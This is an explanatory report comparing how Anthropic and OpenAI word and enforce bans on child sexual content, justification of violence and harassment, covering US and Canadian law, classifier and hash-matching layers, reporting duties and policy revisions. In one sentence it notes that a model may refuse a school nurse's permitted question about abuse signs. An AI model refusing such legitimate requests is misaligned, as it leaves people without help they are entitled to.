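# How AI companies define and enforce bans on child sexual content, the justification of violence, and harassment

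## What AI usage policies prohibit and how they are enforced

A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use or prohibited use policy, is the set of public rules that a company attaches to its AI models. It binds everyone who uses a model, from a person typing into a chatbot to a software firm building a product on it. Almost all companies that offer language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, forbid sexual content involving children, the promotion or justification of violence, and harassment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek word these bans differently, and each company also has to put its wording into a form that software can apply to enormous numbers of conversations.

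The ban on sexual content involving children covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the sexualisation of minors, and grooming. Sexualising a minor means presenting a person under 18 as an object of sexual interest. This category is broader than CSAM because a piece of writing can sexualise a minor without meeting any legal definition of CSAM. Grooming means building a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) prohibits all three and counts material as CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated". It also prohibits non-sexual content such as dangerous challenges for minors and shaming a child's body.

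Harassment is content that threatens, humiliates, intimidates or bullies a person. A request for ten jokes about a classmate's haircut, to post where the classmate will see them, is a mild case. If the jokes are about the classmate's stammer, most policies treat the request as hate speech, because disability, like race or religion, is a protected attribute, a trait that policies give extra protection. Much depends on context, since the same ten jokes might be harmless in a best man's speech.

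Violence is harder to sort, because five different acts share one vocabulary. Suppose a tenant punches his landlord:

| Act | Mild example | Position under the US First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Depicting violence | A short story about the punch | Protected; the Supreme Court has declined to make violent entertainment an unprotected category |
| Threatening it | A message promising the landlord a punch on Friday | Unprotected if it seriously expresses an intent to commit unlawful violence |
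| Inciting it | A speech urging tenants outside the landlord's office to go in and hit him now | Unprotected if it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it |
| Explaining how to do it | A description of how to throw a punch | No category of its own; unprotected when integral to a crime |
| Justifying it | A newspaper column arguing that the landlord deserved it | Generally protected, as "mere advocacy" of force |

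The right-hand column draws on the Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024), a summary by Congress's research staff of the speech that government may and may not restrict. Justification of violence is the one category that AI companies ban but the US government generally cannot punish. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a company can set stricter terms for its own product. But the ban is hard to word, because arguments about just war, revolution and self-defence are all arguments that some violence is justified. A rule applied literally would prohibit a school essay defending the Normandy landings. It would also prohibit a historian's explanation of why an assassin believed he was right, unless the rule distinguished reporting an argument from making one.

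OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical and political talk of violence from conversations that start to move toward threats. This sorts conversations by how dangerous they are, which is not quite the same as sorting them by whether they approve of violence. For example, a calm essay can praise a massacre without containing a threat.

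### Rules for people and rules for the model

A usage policy governs how people use a model. It is separate from model behaviour rules, the documents or training targets that set how the model should answer. OpenAI makes this distinction when it describes users' attempts to generate sexual fantasies about minors as violations of both its "model policies" and its usage policies.

A person who breaks a usage policy can lose their account. When a model breaks its behaviour rules, the company has to fix the defect by retraining the model or putting a filter around it. A model may refuse a request that the usage policy allows, such as a school nurse's clumsily worded question about signs of abuse. A user who gets a prohibited story out of a model has still broken the usage policy, even though the model should have refused.

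### One request, layer by layer

Companies enforce these bans through several layers, on the assumption that each will sometimes fail. OpenAI reports that some users upload abuse images to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description of them. Following one such request, about a single photograph, shows how the layers work together.

Enforcement begins with the training data, before anyone uses the model. OpenAI removes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and other child exploitation material from this data so that the model does not learn to produce it, and reports any confirmed CSAM to the authorities. Filtering alone cannot guarantee that a model won't produce such material. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, the legal scholar Pfefferkorn (2024) expected some photorealistic abuse images to come from models trained without any photographs of abuse.

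When a user uploads an image, software computes its hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI gets its list of hashes from its own child-safety team and from Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection tools. A match is strong evidence that an image is CSAM, but this method only detects images that have already been catalogued. For new images, OpenAI runs Thorn's classifier, a model that scores how likely an image is to be CSAM. Someone must choose the score above which the company acts. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms, which engineers measure with precision, but misses more CSAM, which they measure with recall.

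If both checks miss a request, it reaches the model, which OpenAI has trained to refuse such requests. Whether it refuses depends on how well that training worked. Another classifier can read the whole conversation, or the model's reply before the user sees it, and block what the model failed to refuse. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, also names blocklists, reasoning models and user reports as methods.

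Up to this point, no person has reviewed any content. In its child-safety work, OpenAI brings in expert reviewers only when a classifier flags possible abuse. This protects ordinary users' privacy, but it also means reviewers don't see cases the classifier misses unless someone reports them.

If a user's photograph is child sexual abuse material, OpenAI bans the account immediately, and its investigators watch for the user returning with a new account. If the user comes in through an app that another company built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI instead notifies the developer and gives it the chance to ban the user. OpenAI cuts off the developer only if it fails to fix a persistent problem.

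The last layer is a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that receives such reports through its CyberTipline and makes them available to law enforcement. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a set of proposals for lawmakers and the industry, recommends that a person review a case before it goes to NCMEC. According to the proposals, a good report identifies the suspected offender, includes the file and the prompt, gives times and places, and marks whether the material looks AI-made. It also combines everything about one user, so that investigators don't receive a separate report for every file.

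Some of these layers don't apply to other requests. If a user asks for a sexual story about a fourteen-year-old character without uploading anything, hash matching has no file to compare, but the classifiers, the model's training and the account ban still apply. A report to NCMEC is less certain, because OpenAI commits to notifying NCMEC about accounts that seek this kind of fiction "when apparent CSAM is involved". A request for the newspaper column about the landlord will probably face only the model's training and a text classifier.

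### Why the law treats the child category differently

The report drops out of the fiction case largely because of how US federal law defines the material. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of title 18, "child pornography" (the statutory term for what most people in the field now call CSAM) means a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that meets any one of three conditions:

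- its production involved a real minor engaging in that conduct;
- it is a digital or computer-generated image that is, or is indistinguishable from, an image of a minor engaging in that conduct;
- someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in that conduct.

A minor is anyone under 18. A picture is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor. This definition does not cover drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings.

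This material is treated separately from other sexual content because of the harm to the child who appears in it. As Pfefferkorn recounts, the Supreme Court held in 1982 that the First Amendment does not protect pornography made with real children, whether or not it is legally obscene. In 2002 the Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, because making them harmed no actual child. Congress responded in 2003 with the "indistinguishable" wording. Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see a meaningful difference between the two phrases, and concludes that a wholly synthetic image is probably still protected speech if it is not obscene, depicts no identifiable child and came from a model trained without abuse photographs.

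In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in the case of a man whom prosecutors accuse of making obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and sending some to a minor. The investigation began with a CyberTipline report from Meta. The opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing the images at home, relying on a 1969 precedent about obscenity and the privacy of the home. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain. The judges voiced concern about where those precedents draw the line now that software can make such realistic pictures, but held that only the Supreme Court could move it.

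Meta had to file reports of that kind. Under section 2258A, which PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers* reproduces in full, a provider must report an apparent violation of the child pornography laws to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. A provider may also report signs that such a crime is planned or imminent. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, so a text conversation without images can now trigger it. Providers must also preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days. The Act raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones.

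The statute does not require providers to monitor their users or scan for anything. Under this law, hash matching and classifiers are voluntary, but a provider must report what it discovers. A company that searches more therefore takes on more legal duties.

Companies that find possible CSAM have a strong incentive to report it. Pfefferkorn points out that a provider risks heavy fines for failing to report real CSAM and almost nothing for reporting material that turns out to be lawful. Companies therefore report cartoons, which the reporting duty does not cover, and sometimes innocent family pictures, such as a photo that a parent emailed to a paediatrician. Providers filed more than 31 million reports in 2022, and investigators have to search them for children in present danger. The law also constrains safety work, because its ban on creating CSAM applies even to people testing whether a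 model will produce it.

The definition of child pornography in section 2256 covers only visual depictions, so it excludes written stories, however explicit. Such stories can still be criminal under obscenity law. The defendant in the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America versus Thomas Alan Arthur* (2022) ran a website with more than 25,000 erotic stories, many of them about the sexual abuse of children. Both sides agreed that none of the charged stories and drawings met the definition of child pornography. The court still upheld his obscenity convictions over the stories, citing an older Supreme Court holding that "words alone" can be obscene.

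Obscenity is harder to prove. Taken as a whole, a work must appeal to a prurient interest in sex by community standards and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. It must also depict or describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. The same court reversed one of Arthur's convictions because it did not find the picture, a simple pencil or charcoal drawing, patently offensive. A company applying this test to every story its model wrote would need something like a jury to judge them. A flat ban on sexualising minors in any medium is much easier to apply, and it goes well beyond what federal law defines as child pornography.

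Canada's law comes closer to such a ban. The *Criminal Code* defines "child sexual abuse and exploitation material" to include any writing whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with a person under 18. It also covers writing that advocates or counsels such activity, and audio recordings of either kind. Visual material counts if it shows a person "depicted as" under 18, with no exception for drawings. The Code provides a defence for acts that have a legitimate purpose in justice, science, medicine, education or art and pose no undue risk of harm to minors. The story about the fourteen-year-old character could therefore be a crime in Canada, and prosecutors would not have to prove it obscene.

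### Violence and harassment: rules that companies write themselves

Section 2258A covers only crimes against children. US law sets no general duty to report a chat in which a user threatens a neighbour, praises a massacre or drafts abusive messages to a former partner, so providers largely write those rules themselves. The statute requires reports, but OpenAI's rule only permits them. If its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement", according to a statement quoted by the online magazine Futurism. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI does not automatically refer users who talk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy, and directs them to crisis lines instead.

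Under that wording, the company would not refer the column justifying the punch or most harassment to the police, because neither involves an imminent threat of serious injury. The company chose this threshold and can change it. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister that it had already changed its protocol for referring violent cases to police over the preceding months. The letter came after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had set off a dispute about whether AI companies have a duty to warn.

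## Anthropic: a long list of named prohibitions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bans a long list of named acts in its *Usage Policy*. The version in force since 12 November 2026 has 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to every user. Each section opens with a command, such as "Do Not Compromise Children's Safety", and then gives examples under the words "This includes", so an act can break a rule even if no example names it.

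Because the list is so long, rules on one subject are spread across different sections. Anthropic bans inciting violence in one section and glorifying it in another. Its rule against doxxing (exposing someone's identity or whereabouts to harm them) is in a section on surveillance.

### Sexual content involving children

Anthropic counts anyone under 18 as a child "regardless of jurisdiction", so a lower age of consent in the user's country makes no difference. Users may not create, distribute or promote CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM, or help anyone else create it. They may not use Claude for trafficking, grooming or sextortion (threatening to release a victim's sexual images unless they pay or comply). Anthropic also bans facilitating any child abuse, sexual or not. Its examples include messages that impersonate a child and instructions for concealing abuse, both of which a text model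 could easily write.

A school nurse who asks how abusers explain away injuries needs some of the same facts as an abuser who wants to hide injuries. The rules allow the nurse's question because it doesn't "facilitate" abuse, but Claude has to work out from the conversation whether the nurse or the abuser is asking.

The last two bullets deal with fictional children. Users may not promote paedophilic relationships, including through roleplay, and may not fetishise or sexualise minors, "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model". The sexual story about a fourteen-year-old character therefore violates the policy, whether or not a US court would find it obscene.

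This rule is easier to apply because Anthropic also bans sexually explicit content about adults, so it rarely has to settle a character's age to decide whether an explicit scene is allowed. Age matters more when a passage is suggestive but not explicit. A novel can show two sixteen-year-olds falling in love without presenting either as an object of sexual interest, and the policy doesn't forbid that. But Anthropic gives no test for when a love scene becomes sexualisation.

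Child sexual content is the only one of the three areas in which Anthropic promises to go to the authorities. It will report CSAM, activity that helps produce or spread it, and situations in which a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. A purely fictional story seems to fall outside these categories, unless Anthropic counts written material as CSAM, which the policy does not define. The user could still lose their account.

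### Violence, and the missing word "justify"

The four bullets in Anthropic's main section on violence ban inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour, and giving material support to people or organisations associated with them. They also ban discrimination based on protected attributes, and facilitating or promoting "any act of violence or intimidation" against individuals, groups, animals or property. A separate section on cruel and abusive conduct bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence, gore, sexual violence and animal cruelty.

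None of these clauses contains the word "justify", so whether Anthropic bans justifying violence depends on how broadly one interprets the other verbs. Suppose a student asks Claude for an essay arguing that Brutus was right to kill Julius Caesar, and a second user asks for the same argument about a politician whom a gunman killed last week.

The extremism clause clearly doesn't cover the Caesar essay. It might cover the essay about the gunman if the gunman acted for a terrorist movement, since defending the killing would come close to promoting the movement's violence. It probably wouldn't if the gunman acted on a private grudge, although Anthropic doesn't define violent extremism. Material support fits neither essay well, because the phrase usually refers to money, training, equipment or services, which an independent admirer writing an essay doesn't provide. Propaganda written for the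 movement itself might count as material support.

The ban on glorification applies to graphic violence, so it doesn't cover a sober argument about tyranny, which contains nothing graphic. It would cover an essay that admiringly described Caesar's wounds. If the second user gloated over the politician's pain, Anthropic's harassment rule against celebrating the suffering of individuals would also apply.

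The remaining ban, on promoting any act of violence, fits best but is the hardest to interpret. If "promote" means speaking in favour of an act, both essays break the rule. The school essay defending the Normandy landings does too, because the clause has no exception for war, self-defence or the distant past. If "promote" means making violence more likely, the Caesar essay is harmless, but the essay about last week's killing could encourage a copycat.

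The narrower reading better fits the policy's stated purpose of preventing uses that "create or contribute to real-world harm". But it doesn't settle the case of the newspaper column about the landlord, because although the punch is in the past, someone could still hit the landlord again.

The violence section doesn't name threats, but a message threatening to punch a landlord on Friday is plainly intimidation. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the potential harms.

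### Harassment

Anthropic's central rule on harassment forbids using Claude to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". A second bullet bans coordinating the harassment of a person or group. Anthropic also bans shaming or ranking people's bodies by size or shape, and creating, sharing or threatening to share non-consensual intimate imagery. The imagery ban also covers tools designed to produce such images.

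The central rule against harassment has almost no qualifications. The abuse need not be repeated or severe, and public figures get as much protection as anyone else. Ten jokes about a classmate's haircut break the rule if they humiliate the classmate. Read literally, the rule also prohibits a merciless best man's speech or a satirical sketch about a president. Anthropic's section on disinformation exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but that exemption is part of a rule about impersonation and does not cover harassment. Any exceptions for harassment therefore have to come from Claude when it answers or from Anthropic when it enforces the policy.

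If the jokes are about the classmate's stammer, the discrimination clause applies as well, because Anthropic lists disability among its protected attributes.

The doxxing rule is more carefully worded. It bans identifying or locating people from anonymous activity, or compiling dossiers on them, when the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. The same section exempts journalism that serves none of its prohibited purposes. A reporter who works out which official runs an anonymous propaganda account may therefore be within the rules, but a stalker who runs the same searches on a former partner is breaking them. As with the nurse and the abuser, the two requests could look much alike, and enforcement depends on inferring the user's purpose.

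### How the rules changed between 2023 and 2026

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of the policy, which took effect in September 2023, June 2024 (two versions), September 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) covered each of these subjects in a few lines. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), the first of the two June versions, introduced the long lists. The table compares those two texts with the current one.

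| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | Bans content that describes, encourages or supports child sexual exploitation | Bans facilitating or depicting child abuse | Bans facilitating child abuse |
| Sexualised minors | Bans content related to paedophilia and nudity | Bans fetishising minors | Bans fetishising or sexualising minors, including in fiction and roleplay |
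| Extremist groups | Bans promoting terrorism; no rule about groups | Bans depicting support for them | Bans providing material support for them |
| Graphic violence | No separate rule | Bans promoting, trivialising or depicting it | Bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying it |
| Harassment | Bans shaming, humiliating, bullying and harassing | Adds intimidation and coordinated harassment | Adds doxxing and non-consensual intimate imagery by name |
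| Cruelty toward Claude | No rule | No rule | Bans it when sustained and needless |

The biggest change is that Anthropic's current text allows writers to depict violence, cruelty and abuse, but forbids promoting, trivialising or glorifying them. In June 2024 Anthropic banned depicting graphic violence, sexual violence, animal cruelty or child abuse, as well as gory content "inspired by real acts of violence". Taken literally, those rules would have stopped Claude from helping with most war novels, a survivor's memoir or a detailed history of a massacre.

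This narrowed the rule and changed the kind of judgement it requires. A classifier can detect gore from the words alone, but to detect glorification it has to identify whether the text approves of the gore, and a novel's cruel narrator may express approval that the author doesn't share. Anthropic has therefore moved closer to a ban on approving of violence, without using the word "justify".

The rule about extremist groups moved the other way. A ban on "depicting support" could cover an essay that praised a terrorist organisation, and even a novel in which a character cheers for one. A ban on material support covers neither very well. The 2023 policy told users not to "describe, encourage, support" violent acts, so it would have been the easiest to apply to a defence of an assassination, but also to a police report.

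Anthropic made the changes on depiction and extremist groups sometime between June 2024 and November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the September 2025 version, summarised changes on cybersecurity, political content, law enforcement and high-risk uses, but didn't mention violence, harassment or child safety.

The child section has been both narrowed and broadened. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, preserves the previous wording in its *Provision record*. That wording already included the under-18 definition, the ban on sexualising minors in fiction, and the narrower rule that no longer mentioned depicting abuse. The 2026 revision added bans on helping others to create CSAM and on "other sexually exploitative content involving minors".

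Anthropic also rewrote its promise to report. In 2023 and June 2024, it said it would report any content that exploits or abuses minors, but only "where appropriate". It then dropped that qualification and promised to report CSAM and the coercion or enticement of a minor into sexual activity. It now promises to report CSAM, activity that facilitates it, and imminent risk to a minor, but no longer lists coercion or enticement. This covers some new cases, such as a child in danger from someone other than the user. It could miss an adult's account of having enticed a child years ago, although US law may still require Anthropic to report that.

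The enforcement section now lets Anthropic act if it suspects that a user may have committed a violation. Until November 2026, it let Anthropic restrict an account "if we learn" of one. Rijo points out that the same revision added warnings and limits to the list of penalties. The 2023 policy had also included warnings, but Anthropic later dropped them. The lower standard of evidence suits a system that relies on classifier scores, but it exposes more innocent users to penalties. Anthropic partly offsets this by stating that an automatic block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Even under the old standard, Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of every kind.

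Customers whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked can sometimes apply for looser safeguards. The policy lists programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for people who study extremism or moderate abusive content.

### Cruelty toward the model

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the new version as clarification of existing rules. One exception is the ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models," which appears in the same list as the rules on bullying and harassing people.

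Anthropic intends its rule against cruelty to Claude for extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing and research are all exempt, according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). A user can swear at Claude over a broken program or write a torture scene with it.

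On paper, this gives Claude much narrower protection than people get. A single humiliating joke about a classmate can break the harassment rule, but a single insult to Claude is not a violation.

The penalty is also milder. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by having Claude end the conversation, and that the rule does not specifically mention banning users. Anthropic first gave this ability to two models in August 2025 as part of exploratory work on "potential model welfare", the possibility that a model's interests might matter morally. Claude uses it as a last resort, after several refusals and attempts to redirect the user have failed, and does not use it when someone seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Goa adds that Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations.

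### What Claude itself should refuse

Anthropic also has rules for Claude's own behaviour, which it uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Most of the document relies on Claude's judgement, but it also contains a short list of hard constraints, which are things Claude should never do, whatever its instructions. One of these is generating CSAM. The others concern very large-scale dangers, such as weapons capable of mass casualties and attacks on critical infrastructure.

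No developer or user can switch off a hard constraint. Claude may admit that an argument for crossing one is interesting, but it should still refuse. Askell and colleagues intend these constraints for flagrant cases, where Claude knows that it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. In less certain cases, Claude should use its ordinary judgement.

The list does not include harassment or the justification of violence. For such requests, Claude has to consider how likely and how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would cause it directly. It must weigh these against the value of education, creative work and access to information. The constitution recommends imagining all the people who might send the same message and choosing the response that would work best for the whole group.

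This exercise supports writing a defence of Brutus, because most people who want one are students and the essay would give a would-be assassin nothing useful. It weighs against writing a message meant to frighten a named former partner, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for that and the victim is identifiable.

This reliance on judgement makes the bluntness of the usage policy less of a problem, because Claude can make exceptions that the policy leaves out. For example, Claude might write the sketch about a president even though it violates the policy read literally.

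The two documents also differ on sexual content involving children. The hard constraint covers CSAM, while the usage policy also bans any sexualisation of a minor in fiction. Anthropic covers at least some of the difference with safety training meant to make Claude refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors.

### What Anthropic expects of developers

Many people use Claude through products that outside developers build with Anthropic's API, the interface that connects other software to the model. These developers design their products and decide who can use them, so Anthropic makes them responsible for part of the enforcement.

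Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* explains that developers of every size must follow the usage policy and put appropriate safeguards in place. Forbidding abuse in their own terms is not enough, because customers may still upload CSAM, try to get Claude to produce sexualised content about minors, or use its answers for grooming. Anthropic also monitors API traffic for violations, and some developers consult the guidance only after Anthropic notifies them about prohibited content.

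The guidance suggests that products which let users upload or generate images, or talk to one another, could run their own detection, but it doesn't prescribe a particular system. One option is Thorn's Safer, which combines hash matching with classifiers for new abuse material and signs of grooming. Another is to join the Internet Watch Foundation, which gives members lists of hashes and of web addresses to block. Smaller firms can get templates and advice on reporting through a free programme from the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse.

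Anthropic also reminds US developers that the law requires them to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC. It reports CSAM and other child exploitation to NCMEC too. Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video, so Anthropic's main risks are text and the files users upload.

Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults, but *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) opened the API to organisations that build products for minors, such as tutoring apps, if they add certain safety features and disclose the use of AI. Anthropic's *Guidelines for Organizations Serving Minors* lists age verification, content filtering, monitoring and educational resources among the possible safeguards. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Claude receives before the conversation begins. The guidelines leave much of the choice of safeguards to the organisation,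 on the grounds that it knows best how children will use its product.

For violence and harassment, developers follow Anthropic's general policy. This policy also covers agents, the systems that let Claude act through browsers and other tools. Whoever builds or deploys an agent is responsible for what it does. If a company's agent sends a customer repeated intimidating messages about an unpaid bill, the company has broken Anthropic's rules, even if no employee wrote or read the messages.

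## OpenAI: short rules, a separate guide for the model, and graded penalties

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, puts far less into its public rules than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, covers violence and harassment in one line each, without definitions or examples, and has a longer section on children. A separate document, the Model Spec, contains most of the detail about how a model should answer. OpenAI also has rules for what happens to a user's account if they break the policy.

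### One line for violence and one for harassment

OpenAI lists what customers may not use its services for under the heading "Protect people". The list includes "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", as well as entries on weapons, sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content. The previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), used the same words for all of these.

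OpenAI's entry on violence doesn't mention inciting, promoting or glorifying violence, as Anthropic's does, or justifying it. On the plainest reading, using ChatGPT "for" violence means using it to help hurt someone, so the essay defending Brutus and the newspaper column about the landlord are both within the rules. The entry on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating supports this reading, because it bans "promotion or facilitation", wording that OpenAI didn't use for violence.

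That is fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI may not have worded such a short list as carefully as a lawyer would. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. It could use that clause against someone whose admiration for a recent killer looked dangerous, even if no listed ban applied.

The list also omits hate speech that doesn't amount to violence or harassment. The jokes about a classmate's stammer break the harassment rule because they target a person. But a contemptuous joke about people who stammer in general doesn't clearly break any listed rule, so OpenAI has to rely on the rules it gives the model to stop it.

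If the classmate is under 18, even the jokes about the haircut break a second rule, in the section on children, against shaming or stigmatising a minor's appearance. OpenAI has no equivalent rule for adults, so a best man's speech that mocks the groom mercilessly is less likely to break its policy than Anthropic's, which bans humiliating anyone.

OpenAI's written privacy rule is stricter than Anthropic's. It bans attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by compiling or distributing their private information without authorisation. Anthropic's doxxing rule requires a harmful purpose and exempts some journalism, but OpenAI's rule has neither limit. A reporter who uses ChatGPT to identify the official who runs an anonymous propaganda account could therefore be breaking OpenAI's rule.

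OpenAI can grant partners exceptions to some of its restrictions case by case, and users can appeal penalties. The policy also bans "unsolicited safety testing" and getting around safeguards, so a researcher who wants to test how easily ChatGPT will write abusive messages needs OpenAI's agreement first.

### How the early rules worked

OpenAI's first rules restricted whole types of product, so a tool for writing harmless captions faced much the same obstacles as one for harassing people. According to the current policy's changelog, the company clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval for their applications, and until that November they had to register them. OpenAI then switched to looking for violations with automated and manual checks.

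In *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, Grimm (2026) analyses his experience of being moderated by OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2, in July 2022 over material that mentioned the Pope. He calls the moderation "exhaustively punitive" and describes a pervasive threat of account suspension. In his view, OpenAI's process denied users a proper hearing, freedom to act and dignity. Grimm says that his experience alone can't support statistical conclusions. But the material was relatively benign by his account, which suggests that the system caught much more than dangerous content.

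### Two lists about young people

The 2025 policy had a single list, headed "Keep minors safe", that put CSAM and grooming alongside unhealthy dieting advice, dangerous challenges and access to age-restricted goods. The list therefore combined sexual abuse with the very different problem of apps failing to protect young customers from harms such as extreme diets.

The 2026 revision separates them into two lists. One, on child sexual abuse and exploitation, covers CSAM, grooming, sextortion and sexualising children. The other, on teenagers' use of OpenAI's products, covers age-inappropriate content, dieting, body shaming, dangerous challenges, age-restricted goods, and "underaged sexual or violent roleplay".

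OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the revised rules as "clarified protections for children and teens", but some of the wording is new. The abuse list now names sextortion. It also ends with a ban on any other use or behaviour that supports the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, so new methods can also break the rule.

OpenAI has also changed what it promises to report to NCMEC, from apparent CSAM and "child endangerment" to apparent CSAM and "other child sexual abuse conduct". The new phrase clearly covers a grooming conversation without images, but it doesn't cover daring a child to try a dangerous stunt, which "endangerment" could have included.

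The split also makes the roleplay rule easier to interpret. In the old list, "underaged" could have described either the user or a character. If it described a character, the rule would have stopped an adult from acting out a wartime adventure in which a child gets hurt. The rule now comes under teenagers' use, which suggests that it concerns the user's age. An adult's sexual roleplay with a child character still breaks the ban on sexualising children. The new reading is also awkward, because a strict ban on violent roleplay by teenagers would cover a fifteen-year-old who fights a dragon in a text adventure.

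### What the Model Spec tells the model

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. Root-level rules come only from the Spec and take priority over everything else. Users can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles. Its guidelines are weaker defaults that context can override implicitly.

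OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, this version reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice.

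The Spec's red-line principles are unchanged from the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). They rule out any use of the company's models to help with "critical and high severity harms", a category that includes violence. The examples begin with crimes against humanity, so these principles are aimed at far more serious harms than one person punching another.

The more ordinary rules go back to at least February 2025. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists that version's rules, which sorted content into three classes:

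| Class | What it includes | Can the model transform such content if the user supplies it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors, and nothing else | No |
| Restricted | Hazardous information and sensitive personal data | Yes |
| Sensitive | Erotica and gore, which need an appropriate context | Yes |

Transforming content means, for example, translating, summarising or correcting it. A historian can paste in a soldier's gruesome diary and ask for a translation, even in a setting where the model wouldn't write such a passage itself. But if a user pastes in a sexual story about a fourteen-year-old, the model isn't allowed to help with it, even to fix the spelling. This stops people from avoiding the ban by writing the first draft themselves. Taken literally, the rule also prevents a content moderator from getting a translation of a message that sexualises a child.

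The February 2025 version has three further rules on violence and harassment. The model should not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence, should avoid hateful content directed at protected groups, and should not engage in abuse. The rule on hateful content covers the joke about people who stammer, which the usage policy doesn't clearly cover. These rules probably still apply in substance, since Mowshowitz found that little had changed in practice by October 2026.

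The rule on extremism comes closest to a ban on justifying violence, but it covers only extremist agendas that promote violence. The Brutus essay has no extremist agenda, and the column about the landlord has no agenda beyond one tenant's grievance. An essay praising last week's assassin is harder to classify. If the killer belonged to a violent movement, a persuasive essay written for its supporters would contribute to that movement's agenda, but an analysis of why they found the killing justified would not. If the killer acted on a private grudge, the rule doesn't apply. OpenAI's published rules therefore leave more room for defending violence than Anthropic's ban on promoting "any act of violence".

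This fits OpenAI's broader position on debate. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, states that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. It encourages the model to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting a particular agenda. A student can therefore ask for the best arguments for and against political assassination.

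According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, even when the information is available elsewhere online. The company is restricting reconstructions of attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them, and detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks did. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking.

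These restrictions concern factual detail, so they apply whether or not the user approves of the attack. A criminologist with a good reason to compare two massacres faces the same limits as an admirer of the killers. OpenAI doesn't have to guess which of them is asking, but its model is less useful to the criminologist. The restrictions may not affect someone who wants to discuss whether an attacker's grievance was reasonable.

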